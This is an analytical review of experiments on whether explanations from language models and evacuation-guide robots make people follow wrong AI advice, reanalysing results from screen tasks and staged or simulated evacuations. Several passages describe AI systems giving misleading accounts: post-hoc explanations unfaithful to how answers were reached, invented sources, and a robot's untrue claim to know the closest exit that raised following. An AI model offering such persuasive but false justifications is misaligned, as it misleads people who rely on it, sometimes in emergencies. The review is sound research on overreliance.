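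The visitor does have the exit sign as a second opinion. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) found that showing people a second opinion alongside an AI's judgement of a film review reduced overreliance but also made them reject more of the AI's correct judgements. An exit sign that contradicts the robot might therefore help people reject wrong guidance, but it might also lead them to ignore a correct warning that the stairwell is full of smoke.

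Fok and Weld's argument explains why a reason people cannot check would not help them, but not why it would make them follow the AI more. That requires a further assumption, for example that people take any explanation as a sign of competence. The book-review results also fit the argument poorly, because people who saw highlighted phrases resisted wrong advice slightly better, even though such phrases cannot establish whether a review is positive overall. They may have used the phrases to judge how good the AI was in general, as the participants in the image-classification experiment seem to have done.

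Fok and Weld also object to treating every case of following wrong advice as bad judgement. If an AI is right 99.999% of the time and a person only 60%, the person should follow the AI, even though it will occasionally be wrong. Likewise, a visitor who follows a usually reliable robot into danger may have made a sensible choice. But neither the danger to her nor the effect of the explanation depends on whether her choice was sensible.

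### Effects on average accuracy

Lu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) that found no significant difference in decision performance between people who received AI advice with explanations and people who received it without.

This is a good reason not to expect explanations to improve decisions in general, but it does not rule out an increase in overreliance. In a task with two possible answers, let $a$ be the share of advice that is right. Suppose that explanations raise following by $R$ points when the advice is right and by $W$ points when it is wrong:

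$$\text{change in accuracy} = aR - (1-a)W$$

The AI in the review tasks was right 84% of the time. If explanations made people follow its right advice 2 percentage points more often and its wrong advice 10 points more often, their accuracy would rise by less than a tenth of a point. A study that reported only accuracy would show no effect, even though overreliance had risen by 10 points.

The screen experiments therefore support the first step in the argument about the robot only under some conditions. Explanations often make people follow advice more, which can include wrong advice, but they can reduce overreliance when they make mistakes easy to see. A leading account is that the difference depends on how much effort it takes to check the advice. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account with mazes and small payments, and they caution that it may not hold when a wrong decision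 has serious consequences.

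## Screen experiments with explanations written by language models

A language model can write a polished paragraph for any answer, right or wrong, within seconds. Such a paragraph is closer to what the robot in the corridor says than the highlighted phrases and lists of factors in the older experiments. Language models also make experiments easier to run, because researchers can ask one model to defend both the right and wrong answers, then compare how people respond.

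These experiments measure several things that are easy to confuse. Some count how often people give the same answer as the AI, which is the closest screen equivalent to following a robot's guidance. Others ask people whether the AI's answer is correct, whether its reasoning contains a mistake, or how much they trust the AI.

### Following right and wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of the 48 tasks, and in nine of those 13 the person agreed with it. Those who agreed had an average confidence of 6.15 out of 7. The researchers then had everyone repeat the tasks and question ChatGPT further, such as by asking for a step-by-step explanation or telling it that it was wrong. People gave the same answer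 as before in 44 of 47 tasks, but their confidence rose in 19 tasks and fell in only eight. The sample is too small to settle much, but the result suggests that being able to question a talking robot would not necessarily protect the visitor from wrong guidance.

The researchers preregistered the main experiment, committing to its design and analysis before collecting data. They recruited 308 American adults, who each answered eight two-choice questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Before answering, participants saw a response from Theta, a fictional AI system whose responses the researchers prepared with the language model GPT-4o. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, but participants did not know this and never learned whether an answer was correct.

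The researchers produced the explanations by asking GPT-4o why the right answer was right and, in a separate request, why the wrong answer was right, so every explanation was post-hoc.

When Theta gave no sources, explanations raised agreement with its right answers from 67.2% to 78.2% and with its wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. People agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot got wrong. The 4.6-point increase for wrong answers is not much larger than its standard error, about 3 points if responses are treated as independent. But for the half of Theta's responses that linked to sources, explanations raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%. Averaged over responses with and without links, the increase is 6.7 points with a standard error of about 2.4, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

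People could tell little from the explanations alone about whether an answer was right. When Theta gave no links, they rated how well an explanation justified the answer at 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Explanations also made people more confident after a wrong answer and less likely to ask about it. They wrote a follow-up question for 28% of wrong answers when they saw an explanation, compared with 65% when they saw neither an explanation nor links. If the same happens in the corridor, a visitor who hears about the smoke would be less likely to ask how the robot knows.

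In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria with experience of buying or assessing used cars whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable. Everyone saw photographs, technical details and a verdict from the language model GPT-5.1, which was right 75% of the time according to three car experts. Half also saw a short explanation by the model.

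Explanations raised agreement with right verdicts from 69.9% to 74.6%. People followed wrong verdicts 60.0% of the time without an explanation and 62.3% of the time with one. That difference is not statistically significant, but its margin of error runs from roughly 4 points less following of wrong advice to 9 points more, so the experiment could not rule out an increase as large as the one Kim and colleagues found.

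The explanations in this study also improved accuracy by about 3 points. The earlier formula for changes in accuracy predicts this improvement when an AI is right three quarters of the time and people follow it somewhat more often. If the AI had been right only a quarter of the time, the same changes in how often people followed it would have made them slightly less accurate. Mishra and colleagues therefore do not take the improvement as evidence that people got better at spotting bad advice.

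Another part of their experiment had a larger effect on how often people followed wrong advice. Some participants also saw what the model concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone. When these two conclusions agreed, showing them raised the rate of following wrong advice from 62.5% to 75.0%, even though both came from the same model and the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. Showing that the conclusions disagreed made no difference. The result for wrong advice rests on only eight cars, but it suggests that a robot might be persuasive if it said that its camera and smoke sensor both indicated a fire, even if one faulty program had interpreted both signals.

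Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, wanted problems that people would struggle to check. They took mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from a very hard Indian entrance exam and recruited people who had finished high school but lacked the expertise to solve them. Each person saw eight questions with answers by the language model DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged right or wrong. Accepting an answer as correct is close to following advice, though not quite the same. An explanation that argued for the answer raised acceptance of right answers from 60.4% to 74.0% and of wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0%.

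The next table compares the explanation effect and discrimination in the three experiments.

| Experiment | Follow right answers, without and with explanation | Follow wrong answers, without and with explanation | Explanation effect | Discrimination, without and with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, no links | 67.2%, 78.2% | 78.2%, 82.8% | 4.6 points | −11.0, −4.6 |
| Kim and colleagues, links | 73.4%, 79.9% | 68.2%, 76.9% | 8.7 points | 5.2, 3.0 |
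| Mishra and colleagues | 69.9%, 74.6% | 60.0%, 62.3% | 2.3 points | 9.9, 12.3 |
| Palod and colleagues | 60.4%, 74.0% | 54.2%, 58.0% | 3.8 points | 6.2, 16.0 |

The explanation effect is positive in every row but never large. A rough average, weighted toward the more precise experiments, is about 5 points with a standard error of about 2. This average is only a guide to the effect's size because the tasks differ so much. The average also depends heavily on the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the only one of the three that by itself shows a clear effect on wrong answers.

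The explanations mainly made people follow the AI more often, which means following more of its mistakes too. They did not make people noticeably worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and in three of the four rows this ability improved.

### Sources and contradictions

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links had a different effect from explanations. Without an explanation, adding three links lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4%. When an explanation came with the links, agreement with wrong answers was 76.9%, so most of the benefit disappeared.

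This may have happened partly because people read the explanation and didn't look further. They opened a link for 28% of the wrong answers that came without an explanation and 22% of those that came with one, although this difference could be due to chance. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. People chose whether to open a link, so those who did may have been more careful.

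The links led to real and mostly accurate pages. Some participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, which would be a problem if the system had invented the links. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that language models sometimes invent sources, but they did not test how people respond to fake ones.

A guide robot might come closest to citing a source by showing a live picture of the stairwell on its screen. The visitor would have to stop and look at it, and she might not, since most people in the experiment did not click on a link even though they were sitting safely at a computer. An old picture, or one of another stairwell, might reassure her without giving her any way to find the mistake.

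People also noticed some contradictions. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, 83.3% when it was consistent, and about 73% when there was no explanation.

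This implies that the average effect of explanations on wrong answers understates the effect of consistent explanations, which raised agreement by about 10 points. However, the comparison is weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers did not choose which explanations would contain contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Contradictions within an explanation would probably not help the visitor much. She hears one sentence about smoke, which contradicts the exit sign but is too short to contradict itself in any obvious way. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and if newer models contradict themselves less often, people will lose one of the few warnings they noticed without training.

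### Arguments for and against

Palod and colleagues tested whether people would judge more carefully if the explanation also argued against the answer. Five groups of 25 people saw the answers, each group with a different text or none. One group saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), and another saw a summary of it. They defined "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

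| Text shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discrimination | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% |
| Arguments for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% |

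Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments for and against help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures do not support this well. People who saw reasoning traces accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw no explanation. Every group that saw some text was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the group that saw none, and the group that saw reasoning traces did as well as the group that saw arguments for and against.

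False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was also highest without an explanation, although the paper claims that explanations increase it. With one-sided explanations, people accepted more wrong answers, but their acceptance of right answers rose so much more that the share fell. The share is useful to someone deciding whether to believe an answer they have already accepted, but it can fall even when more people follow wrong guidance.

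The groups are too small to show whether explanations make people accept more or fewer wrong answers. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference between two groups has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Acceptance of wrong answers was 3.8 points higher with one-sided explanations and 7.3 points lower with arguments for and against, but both differences are compatible with no effect. Reliably detecting a true difference of 3.8 points would take more than 600 people per group. The increases in acceptance of right answers are better supported. They were about 14 points with both one-sided explanations and reasoning traces, which is about twice their standard error.

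Giving arguments for and against an answer may still be a good idea. In the paper's printed example, though, the arguments against a correct answer mostly list mistakes that someone could have made, such as misapplying a rule or forgetting a factor. Someone could write such warnings without knowing whether the answer is wrong, and they could make people doubt right answers too. The two-sided text could also be up to 500 words long, twice the limit for the one-sided text, so length may explain part of any difference.

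The researchers also asked participants whether each text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. People said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations and 57% of the reasoning traces. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the one-sided explanations after seeing the answers, so they were not a record of how DeepSeek R1 reached those answers. People's responses seem to have depended on what *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* calls plausibility (how coherent and understandable an explanation seems) rather than on faithfulness.

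People's sense that they had understood was also a poor sign of good judgement. When they found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Most answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so a confusing trace was a useful warning. A summary or a fluent explanation written afterwards could remove that warning.

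### Explaining only when trust is low

A system could choose when to give an explanation instead of changing its content. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this with members of the public answering science questions and doctors diagnosing invented patients. In each of 30 cases, participants gave their own answer, saw advice from a simulated AI, and could then change their answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

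Trust ratings did predict what doctors did next. In cases where they had initially disagreed with the AI, doctors switched to 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. In the same set of cases, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers then had GPT-4o write explanations that supported the advice. One group saw them for every case, another only when their trust was 4 or lower, and a third never saw them. When trust was low, people in the second group rejected 13% to 31% fewer correct recommendations than people who never saw explanations. Showing explanations every time brought no similar improvement, and it made doctors less accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always saw explanations read many misleading ones and so trusted explanations less.

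When trust was above 8, the researchers tried counter-explanations, which gave one or two reasons why the advice might be wrong. These reduced overreliance by 10% to 23%. In the science task, a forced ten-second pause with no extra text also reduced overreliance. Counter-explanations might therefore work partly by slowing people down, which would be impractical for a robot guiding people during a fire.

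The groups had only 20 or 30 people each. People were randomly assigned to them, but explanations can change trust, so the people who reached low or high trust in one group may not resemble those who reached it in another. This makes comparisons between groups at those moments less reliable. The comparisons over all cases in which people initially disagreed with the AI avoid most of this problem, and they generally showed smaller improvements.

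A robot using this method would need to know how much the visitor trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from people's behaviour over many cases but could not do so accurately, and the visitor may meet the robot only once. Giving supporting explanations to every hesitant visitor would also persuade some who were right to hesitate.

### Confident wording

Language models often use confident wording. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects readers. Each of 800 online workers saw a picture of a social situation with a short description, a model's step-by-step reasoning about it, and the model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound, but in the rest the researchers had left out an important step, added a contradiction or inserted an invented detail. They also varied the wording, using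 words such as "might" and "perhaps" in the hedged version and "definitely" and "obvious" in the confident one.

People reported an error in 50.4% of cases with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. The drop from neutral to confident wording was statistically significant. Agreement with the verdict (3.70, 3.85 and 3.78 on a seven-point scale) and trust (2.56, 2.70 and 2.70) hardly changed.

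The drop might mean that confident wording made people less willing to report errors, real or imagined, rather than worse at finding mistakes. The rates for the three kinds of wording average about 46%, while people reported errors in 58% of the flawed reasoning on average and in 16% of the sound reasoning. So the figures for wording appear to include sound reasoning, in which any reported error is a false alarm.

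It is also unclear whether confident wording would make people more likely to follow wrong advice. The participants rated agreement and trust but did not have to act on the verdict, and moral questions often have no answer that everyone accepts. Every participant saw some reasoning, so the experiment did not measure the effect of adding an explanation. A robot can also convey certainty through its voice and face, which these texts lacked.

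The kind of mistake affected how often people reported an error more than the wording did. People reported an error in 69% of the reasoning with contradictions and 66% with invented details, but only 39% with a missing step. A contradiction is visible in the text, but to notice a missing step, a reader has to work out what should have been there. Park and colleagues found that missing steps were the most common error in six AI models' reasoning about similar scenarios. The robot in the corridor could make this kind of mistake if it correctly reported that its camera had recorded smoke in the stairwell but left out that the recording was from last week's drill.

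People who missed an error rated their agreement at 4.08 and their trust at 3.12, almost the same as the ratings from people who read sound reasoning. Those who noticed an error gave ratings of 3.30 and 1.99. Spotting a mistake may have lowered trust, but people who already disagreed with a verdict may also have looked harder for mistakes. Similarly, a visitor who already suspects that the stairs are unsafe might not question the robot's sentence about smoke.

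In all these explanations, either the system made the mistakes or researchers inserted them. A separate experiment with 205 people examined manipulated explanations, which pose a different danger from honest mistakes.

### Why the results differ

In experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Mishra and colleagues, people followed wrong advice slightly more often when it came with an explanation. Only the effect in Kim and colleagues' experiment was large enough to distinguish from chance. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies about whether explanations increase overreliance therefore reflects the precision of their estimates.

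The tasks may account for the rest. People answering trivia questions usually had only a hunch and whatever Theta told them, so a paragraph of plausible facts could make a big difference. People judging cars had photographs, technical details and their own experience, and had to look at each car for at least 20 seconds, so an explanation could add little. They also followed wrong advice less often to begin with, which left more room for an increase, so a ceiling does not explain the smaller effect.

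Some of these results fit the argument that explanations help only when people can use them to verify an answer. Links to accurate pages helped people reject wrong answers, while explanations without links did not. But the argument does not explain why one-sided explanations and reasoning traces seemed to help participants tell right answers from wrong ones on exam problems that most of them could not solve. The participants may have known enough to notice a flawed argument, even if they could not have produced a correct one. If so, the visitor is worse off than they were, because the sentence about smoke gives her no reasoning to examine.

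Feedback could matter too. In the experiments by Srinivasan and Thomason, people learned the correct answer after each of 30 cases, so they could discover that a convincing explanation might be wrong. The participants in Kim's experiment got no such feedback, and neither would the visitor.

Some disagreements come from the choice of measure. One-sided explanations of the exam answers look helpful when judged by accuracy or false trust, but not when judged by acceptance of wrong answers. Confident wording looks harmful when judged by reported errors, but makes almost no difference to agreement or trust.

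The length of the explanations also makes these results harder to apply. Those in Kim's experiment had up to 180 words, which would take more than a minute to say aloud at 150 words a minute. The longest two-sided texts on the exam problems would take over three minutes, while the robot's sentence about smoke takes a few seconds. None of these experiments tested an explanation that short, or one that people could only hear.

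## Evacuation experiments with guiding robots

In evacuation experiments, people have to choose a direction within seconds and walk that way. Most of the robots point or lead the way without saying why, so the results mainly show how many people follow a robot that gives no explanation.

### Robots that give no reason

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, staged an emergency for 26 people who had already met the robot in a harmless task. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the robot was labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side and controlled by a hidden researcher. It led people to a conference room, in some cases after entering the wrong room and circling twice. Once the door was closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm.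 When people opened the door, they saw the robot lit up and pointing its arms towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway they had come in through.

All 26 participants followed the robot, although half had watched it perform badly minutes earlier. With a sample this small, the true rate of following could still be as low as about 87%.

The researchers also ran smaller exploratory versions of the experiment, which brought the total to 42 volunteers. In one, an experimenter told people that the robot had broken down. In another, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave through the safe entrance they had used. Participants started to question the robot when it made obvious errors during the emergency, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute.

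The researchers suspect that people saw the robot as an authority figure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes them as writing that "participants seem willing to believe in the stated purpose of the robot". The label on the robot's side may therefore have had some of the same effect as a spoken explanation, because people could read what the robot was for before it pointed anywhere.

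In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) describe a larger experiment at Pennsylvania State University. They set off a smoke alarm without warning, and a robot offered to lead people to a distant, less familiar exit. They tested 112 people, some alone and some in groups, and report that 95.28% followed the robot. That percentage doesn't match any whole number of people out of 112, but it does match 101 out of 106, so they probably left a few people out of the calculation.

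*Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) describes what appears to be one condition of the same experiment. A remote-controlled robot with two arms guided each person to a cubicle, where they read an article. Four minutes later the alarms sounded, and the robot gestured towards the door and led the way to the farther of two exits. Signs marked both, and nobody gave participants a reason to prefer either. Twelve of the 14 people followed the robot.

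Neither experiment compared a robot that gave reasons with one that did not.

### The closest test of explanations

Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, did make this comparison, but in an online simulation. They recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them $3 each. A robot guided participants through a simulated office to a meeting room, taking a pointless figure of eight around some cubicles on the way. In pilot studies, 64% of people rated its guidance on this route as bad.

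An emergency then began and a countdown timer appeared. A crowd of animated people ran to the left while the robot, waiting at the door, pointed to the right. The researchers counted a participant as following the robot if they ended up in the corridor leading to the exit it pointed to.

Each of four groups saw a different message from the robot. Every message began "Excuse me, would you like to follow me", and three added a reason modelled on the photocopier study. The placebic reason was "because I am a robot". A fifth group, which saw no message, came from an earlier experiment in the same simulation. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

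| Message | Followed the robot | Difference from the bare request |
|---|---|---|
| None (earlier experiment) | 7 of 59 (11.86%) | −10 points |
| Bare request | 13 of 59 (22.03%) | |
| "because I am a robot" | 15 of 60 (25%) | +3 points |
| "because I am an emergency robot" | 19 of 60 (31.67%) | +10 points |
| "because I know the closest exit" | 26 of 59 (44.07%) | +22 points |

Three differences were statistically significant. The "emergency robot" and "closest exit" messages did better than no message, and the "closest exit" message also did better than the bare request. The placebic message did not differ significantly from any other condition.

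The placebic message raised following by 13 points compared with no message, with a margin of error from about a 1-point decrease to a 27-point increase. The paper's abstract nevertheless claims that explanations increase following "even if these messages are uninformative", while its conclusion leaves the matter to future work because the result was not significant.

That comparison also mixes two effects, because the placebic message both asks people to follow and gives an empty reason. Comparing it with the bare request, which only asks, gives a better estimate of what the reason added. The difference is 3 points, with a standard error of about 8. A modest effect remains possible, but one as large as the 33 points in the photocopier study looks unlikely.

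The evidence for an effect of the relevant reason is much stronger, though not conclusive. Five groups make ten possible pairs, and testing each pair at the usual 5% level makes it more likely that at least one difference will appear significant by chance. If the threshold is divided by ten to allow for this, only the difference between the "closest exit" message and no message remains significant. However, Nayyar and colleagues used nearly the same message in a second experiment with new participants, and 42.37% followed, so the earlier 44% was evidently not a fluke.

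This pattern is more consistent with theories in which people weigh a reason's content than with mindless acceptance. The share of people who followed the robot was 19 percentage points higher with the relevant reason than with the placebic one, with a standard error of about 8.5 points. The difference was not significant in the paper's own test, but that test also distinguished people who followed the crowd from people who followed neither the robot nor the crowd. A timer on a screen also poses little danger, so the experiment may not show whether danger makes people less attentive. Nayyar and colleagues predict that placebic reasons would be more influential in a real evacuation.

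The most effective reason, that the robot knew of a closer exit, was also untrue, because both exits were the same distance away. Participants could not see either exit without moving a long way, and their only evidence of the robot's knowledge of the building was the silly route it had taken to the meeting room. Like the sentence about smoke, the message was relevant to the choice, and people could not check it from where they stood.

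The earlier experiment, in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2019), tested silent robots with and without a crowd, and with and without the detour. When a crowd ran the other way, 45% of people followed a robot that had made no mistake, compared with 11.86% for one that had taken the detour. Adding "because I know the closest exit" raised the share following the robot that had taken the detour to 44.07%, almost the same as for the robot that had made no mistake. The share following the crowd fell from 77.97% to 45.76%.

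The 22-point gain over the bare request is also several times the average effect of about 5 points in the experiments with explanations written by language models. Its margin of error is wide, from roughly 6 to 39 points, but even the low end is no smaller than that average. The gain may have been larger because participants had little to go on except a crowd, a robot and a few words.

### Longer messages

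In their second experiment, Nayyar and colleagues used the same simulation with 116 people to test whether a longer explanation would lead more people to follow the robot.

The concise message had 14 words and the long one had 64. The long message said that an emergency had occurred in another part of the building, that the robot knew where it was and had learned all the exits, and that it could use its camera to find the closest unblocked one. People followed the robot in 38.60% of cases with the long message and 42.37% with the concise one. The difference has a standard error of about 9 points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction, but it does not support the idea that hurried people treat length as a sign of a good argument.

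In a simulation whose timer started at 40 seconds, people who saw the long message took 7.47 seconds longer to get out. The paper reports this difference as highly significant, with a p-value of 0.004. However, the reported test statistic, 2.04 with 29 degrees of freedom, would give a p-value of about 0.05. One of these numbers must be wrong, so the delay is less certain than the reported p-value suggests.

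Speech would probably lengthen the delay, because a robot speaking 150 words a minute would need about 26 seconds to say the long message and 6 to say the concise one. A robot that led the way while it talked would lose less time, because people could walk while they listened.

A language model that talks at length in an emergency therefore seems likely to waste time without gaining followers. This is not very reassuring, because developers can tell a model to keep its answers short, and the short reason was the one that worked. A language model could also choose a reason that fits the situation, such as telling the visitor why she should not take the stairs. The experiment did not test reasons of that kind, since neither message in the simulation explained what was wrong with the way the crowd was running.

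### Limits of the simulation

Participants in this experiment saw only an animated robot and read its messages as text. *Interactive and Collaborative Robot assisted Emergency Evacuations*, a February 2020 poster on the project, mentions simulation results suggesting that explanations may cause overtrust, and announces experiments with physical robots starting in mid-March. The researchers postponed those experiments because of the pandemic. When the Penn State team later evacuated people from a building with a real alarm, the comparisons it reported were between individuals and groups and between one robot and several.

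Comparisons with the group that saw no message are also weak. Its members used the same simulation, but the researchers recruited them for an earlier study, so they may have differed from the later participants in ways that affect whether people follow the robot. Comparisons among the four messages don't have this problem, which is another reason to use the bare request as the baseline.

The two exits were equally far away, so someone who followed the robot got out just as easily as someone who followed the crowd, and following it was not an error. The experiment therefore measured how much giving a reason increases compliance with neutral advice, but it could not measure overreliance or whether a reason makes people worse at telling good guidance from bad. Nayyar and Wagner treat extra followers as a benefit, because a robot that draws some people away from a crowd can relieve a dangerous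 bottleneck at an exit.

The reason would probably still work, though, if the robot's exit were dangerous. People in the simulation did not know that the exits were equally far away. If the robot's corridor had led to a fire they could not see, they would have had the same information when they chose, and presumably about 44% would still have started to follow the robot. But the simulation cannot show how many would have turned back at the first sign of smoke.

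### The ceiling

An explanation could have substantially increased the share of people who followed the robot in the simulation, but by at most five percentage points in the experiments in real buildings, where 95% or more followed a robot that gave no reason.

Such a ceiling limits what an experiment can show, but it is not evidence that reasons are weak. To see the difference, it helps to use odds, which are the number of people who follow divided by the number who do not. In the simulation, the "closest exit" reason changed the odds from 13 to 46 into 26 to 33, which multiplies them by about 2.8. Suppose that a reason is exactly as powerful in a real building where 95% already follow:

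$$\frac{0.95}{0.05}\times 2.8 \approx 53, \qquad \frac{53}{53+1}\approx 0.98$$

The same reason that adds 22 points in the simulation would then add 3 in the building. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, an experiment would need about 70 people per group in the simulation and about 500 per group in the building. If researchers staged a smoke alarm in which the robot gave reasons to 50 people and no reasons to another 50, they would very probably not detect the effect.

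If nearly everyone follows a silent robot to the wrong exit, a fluent explanation can hardly lead many more people there, and it is more useful to study how to get people to stop following the robot. Georgia Tech Research Institute quotes Alan Wagner, who worked on both the 2016 experiment and the simulations, as saying that preventing people from trusting these robots too much might now be the more important question.

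A robot's reasons could matter more when people hesitate to follow it. In the simulation with silent robots that led people to the exit, 75% of people followed when there was no crowd and the robot had made no earlier mistake. An earlier mistake reduced this to 60%, a crowd to 45%, and both together to 11.86%. An exit sign may not be enough to make people hesitate, since the doorway that participants ignored in the 2016 experiment also had signs.

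How the robot guides people also matters a lot. Nayyar and Wagner compared a robot that led people all the way with a chain of robots that stood still, each pointing to the next. With no crowd and no earlier mistake, 26.67% of participants followed the pointing robots, compared with 75% for the robot that led. This 48-point gap is larger than the effect of any message. The robot in the corridor stands and points, so these figures suggest that many visitors might ignore it until it gave them a reason. The figures from the real building with smoke suggest that they would follow it anyway. The two kinds of experiment differ in realism, label, type of robot and much else, so they do not show which of these explains the different results.

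The dark room in the 2016 experiment may be the best place to look for an effect of explanations in a real building. Some people were reluctant to go there when the robot pointed to it, and a sentence such as "the exit is behind the furniture" might have persuaded them. If so, explanations would cause harm by overcoming sensible doubts, and an experiment that gave people no reason to doubt the robot would not detect this.

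### Following without trust

In *More Than Trust*, Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) argue that a 95% rate of following should not be read as a 95% rate of trust. They point out that Robinette and colleagues asked participants directly whether their decision to use the robot meant that they trusted it, which may have nudged them into saying yes. In their own three pilot studies, Weerawardhana and colleagues asked participants a more open question about why they had complied.

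One study described three situations in which people meet an unfamiliar robot and have to decide at once what to do. In the first, a fire alarm sounds and the robot says, "This is not a drill. Please follow me to the assembly point." In the second, the robot asks for the person's identity card, and in the third it asks them to unplug a cable from a broken cleaning robot. The participants only said what they would do, so the results concern intentions.

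In the study of who was responsible for the robot, 47 of 50 people said they would follow it in the fire. Many said they had no alternative. One wrote that "my only option is to follow", and another would rather gamble that the robot was part of the organisation than stay in a fire. Weerawardhana and colleagues conclude that people in an emergency may not feel they have a choice, and that if they don't, following the robot is poor evidence that they trust it.

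This account doesn't easily explain the 2016 experiment, where participants could have left through the marked doorway they had used earlier. Smoke in the hallway may have made that route look closed, or people under pressure may stop searching once someone offers a plan. In either case, participants could have followed the robot while hardly trusting it.

Survey answers can also differ from behaviour in the other direction. In the simulation with different messages, 47.44% of people reported choosing to use the robot's guidance, but only about 31% of those who saw a message ended up in the robot's corridor. Some may have started following the robot and then changed course or run out of time.

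The pilot studies also show the ceiling effect. When Weerawardhana and colleagues told people that a fire marshal had deployed the robot, the number willing to follow it in the fire rose only from 47 to 48. A researcher who tested only the fire would have concluded that such assurances do nothing, but they had more effect in the other two situations. Naming a security guard raised the number from 13 to 19 for the identity card, and naming a maintenance officer raised it from 16 to 22 for the cable.

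Assurances also made a few participants more suspicious, because a claim about who sent the robot reminded them that someone could have programmed it to say anything. One said the robot could be lying. The visitor might also suspect that the robot was lying about the smoke, but she would have much less time to think about it.

Another 50 people ranked six things the robot could add to its instruction. For the fire, the most common first choice was repeating the instruction with nothing added (12 people), followed by pointing to the fire evacuation notice (11). A simple promise that the assembly point was safe had the best average ranking, so there was no clear winner. In their comments, people most often asked for brevity, and one wrote that statistics don't seem important when you need to evacuate. But people may be poor judges of what would persuade them. In the simulation, where they had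 to act, twice as many people followed the robot when it gave a relevant reason as when it only made a request.

If people follow a robot because they see no alternative, its explanation would have little effect on someone who is lost. It could have more effect on someone who already has a plan, such as taking the stairs, because it can make that plan look dangerous. An experiment could separate these cases by telling some participants about another exit beforehand and measuring trust separately from whether participants follow the robot.

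### Later experiments

Later evacuation studies have mostly varied how robots move and what they look like. In *Nudging or Waiting?* (Hu, Ryu and colleagues, 2023), 20 people had three minutes to leave a smoky virtual school while collecting items for a cash bonus, which they lost if they did not get out. One robot kept heading for the exit and came back only when it lost sight of the person. The other stayed close and waited until the person was ready. Both displayed a map with arrows. The insistent robot was more effective at getting people out on their first attempt, although it offered no argument. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* used a virtual hotel to test how a group of four robots should give way to someone escaping along a narrow corridor, not what the robots should tell them.

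*See Something, Say Something* (2026) tests a robot that words its hazard warnings according to how serious the hazard is. The researchers measured trust, comprehension and preference. The participants were bystanders who did not have to act on the warnings, so the results do not show whether anyone would follow them.

Two experiments without robots suggest that people may follow a voice over a sign. In *A Virtual Reality Experiment on Visual and Auditory Guidance for Egress* (2025), people had to escape a fire in a road tunnel while cues contradicted each other. They were most likely to rely on audio instructions and often disregarded the exit signs. The researchers conclude that people favour temporary cues, which could carry current information, over permanent ones. That is usually sensible, since a permanent sign does not change with the location of the fire. The visitor could therefore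 have a good reason to believe a robot over the sign above the stairwell door, especially if the robot mentions smoke, which sounds like current information.

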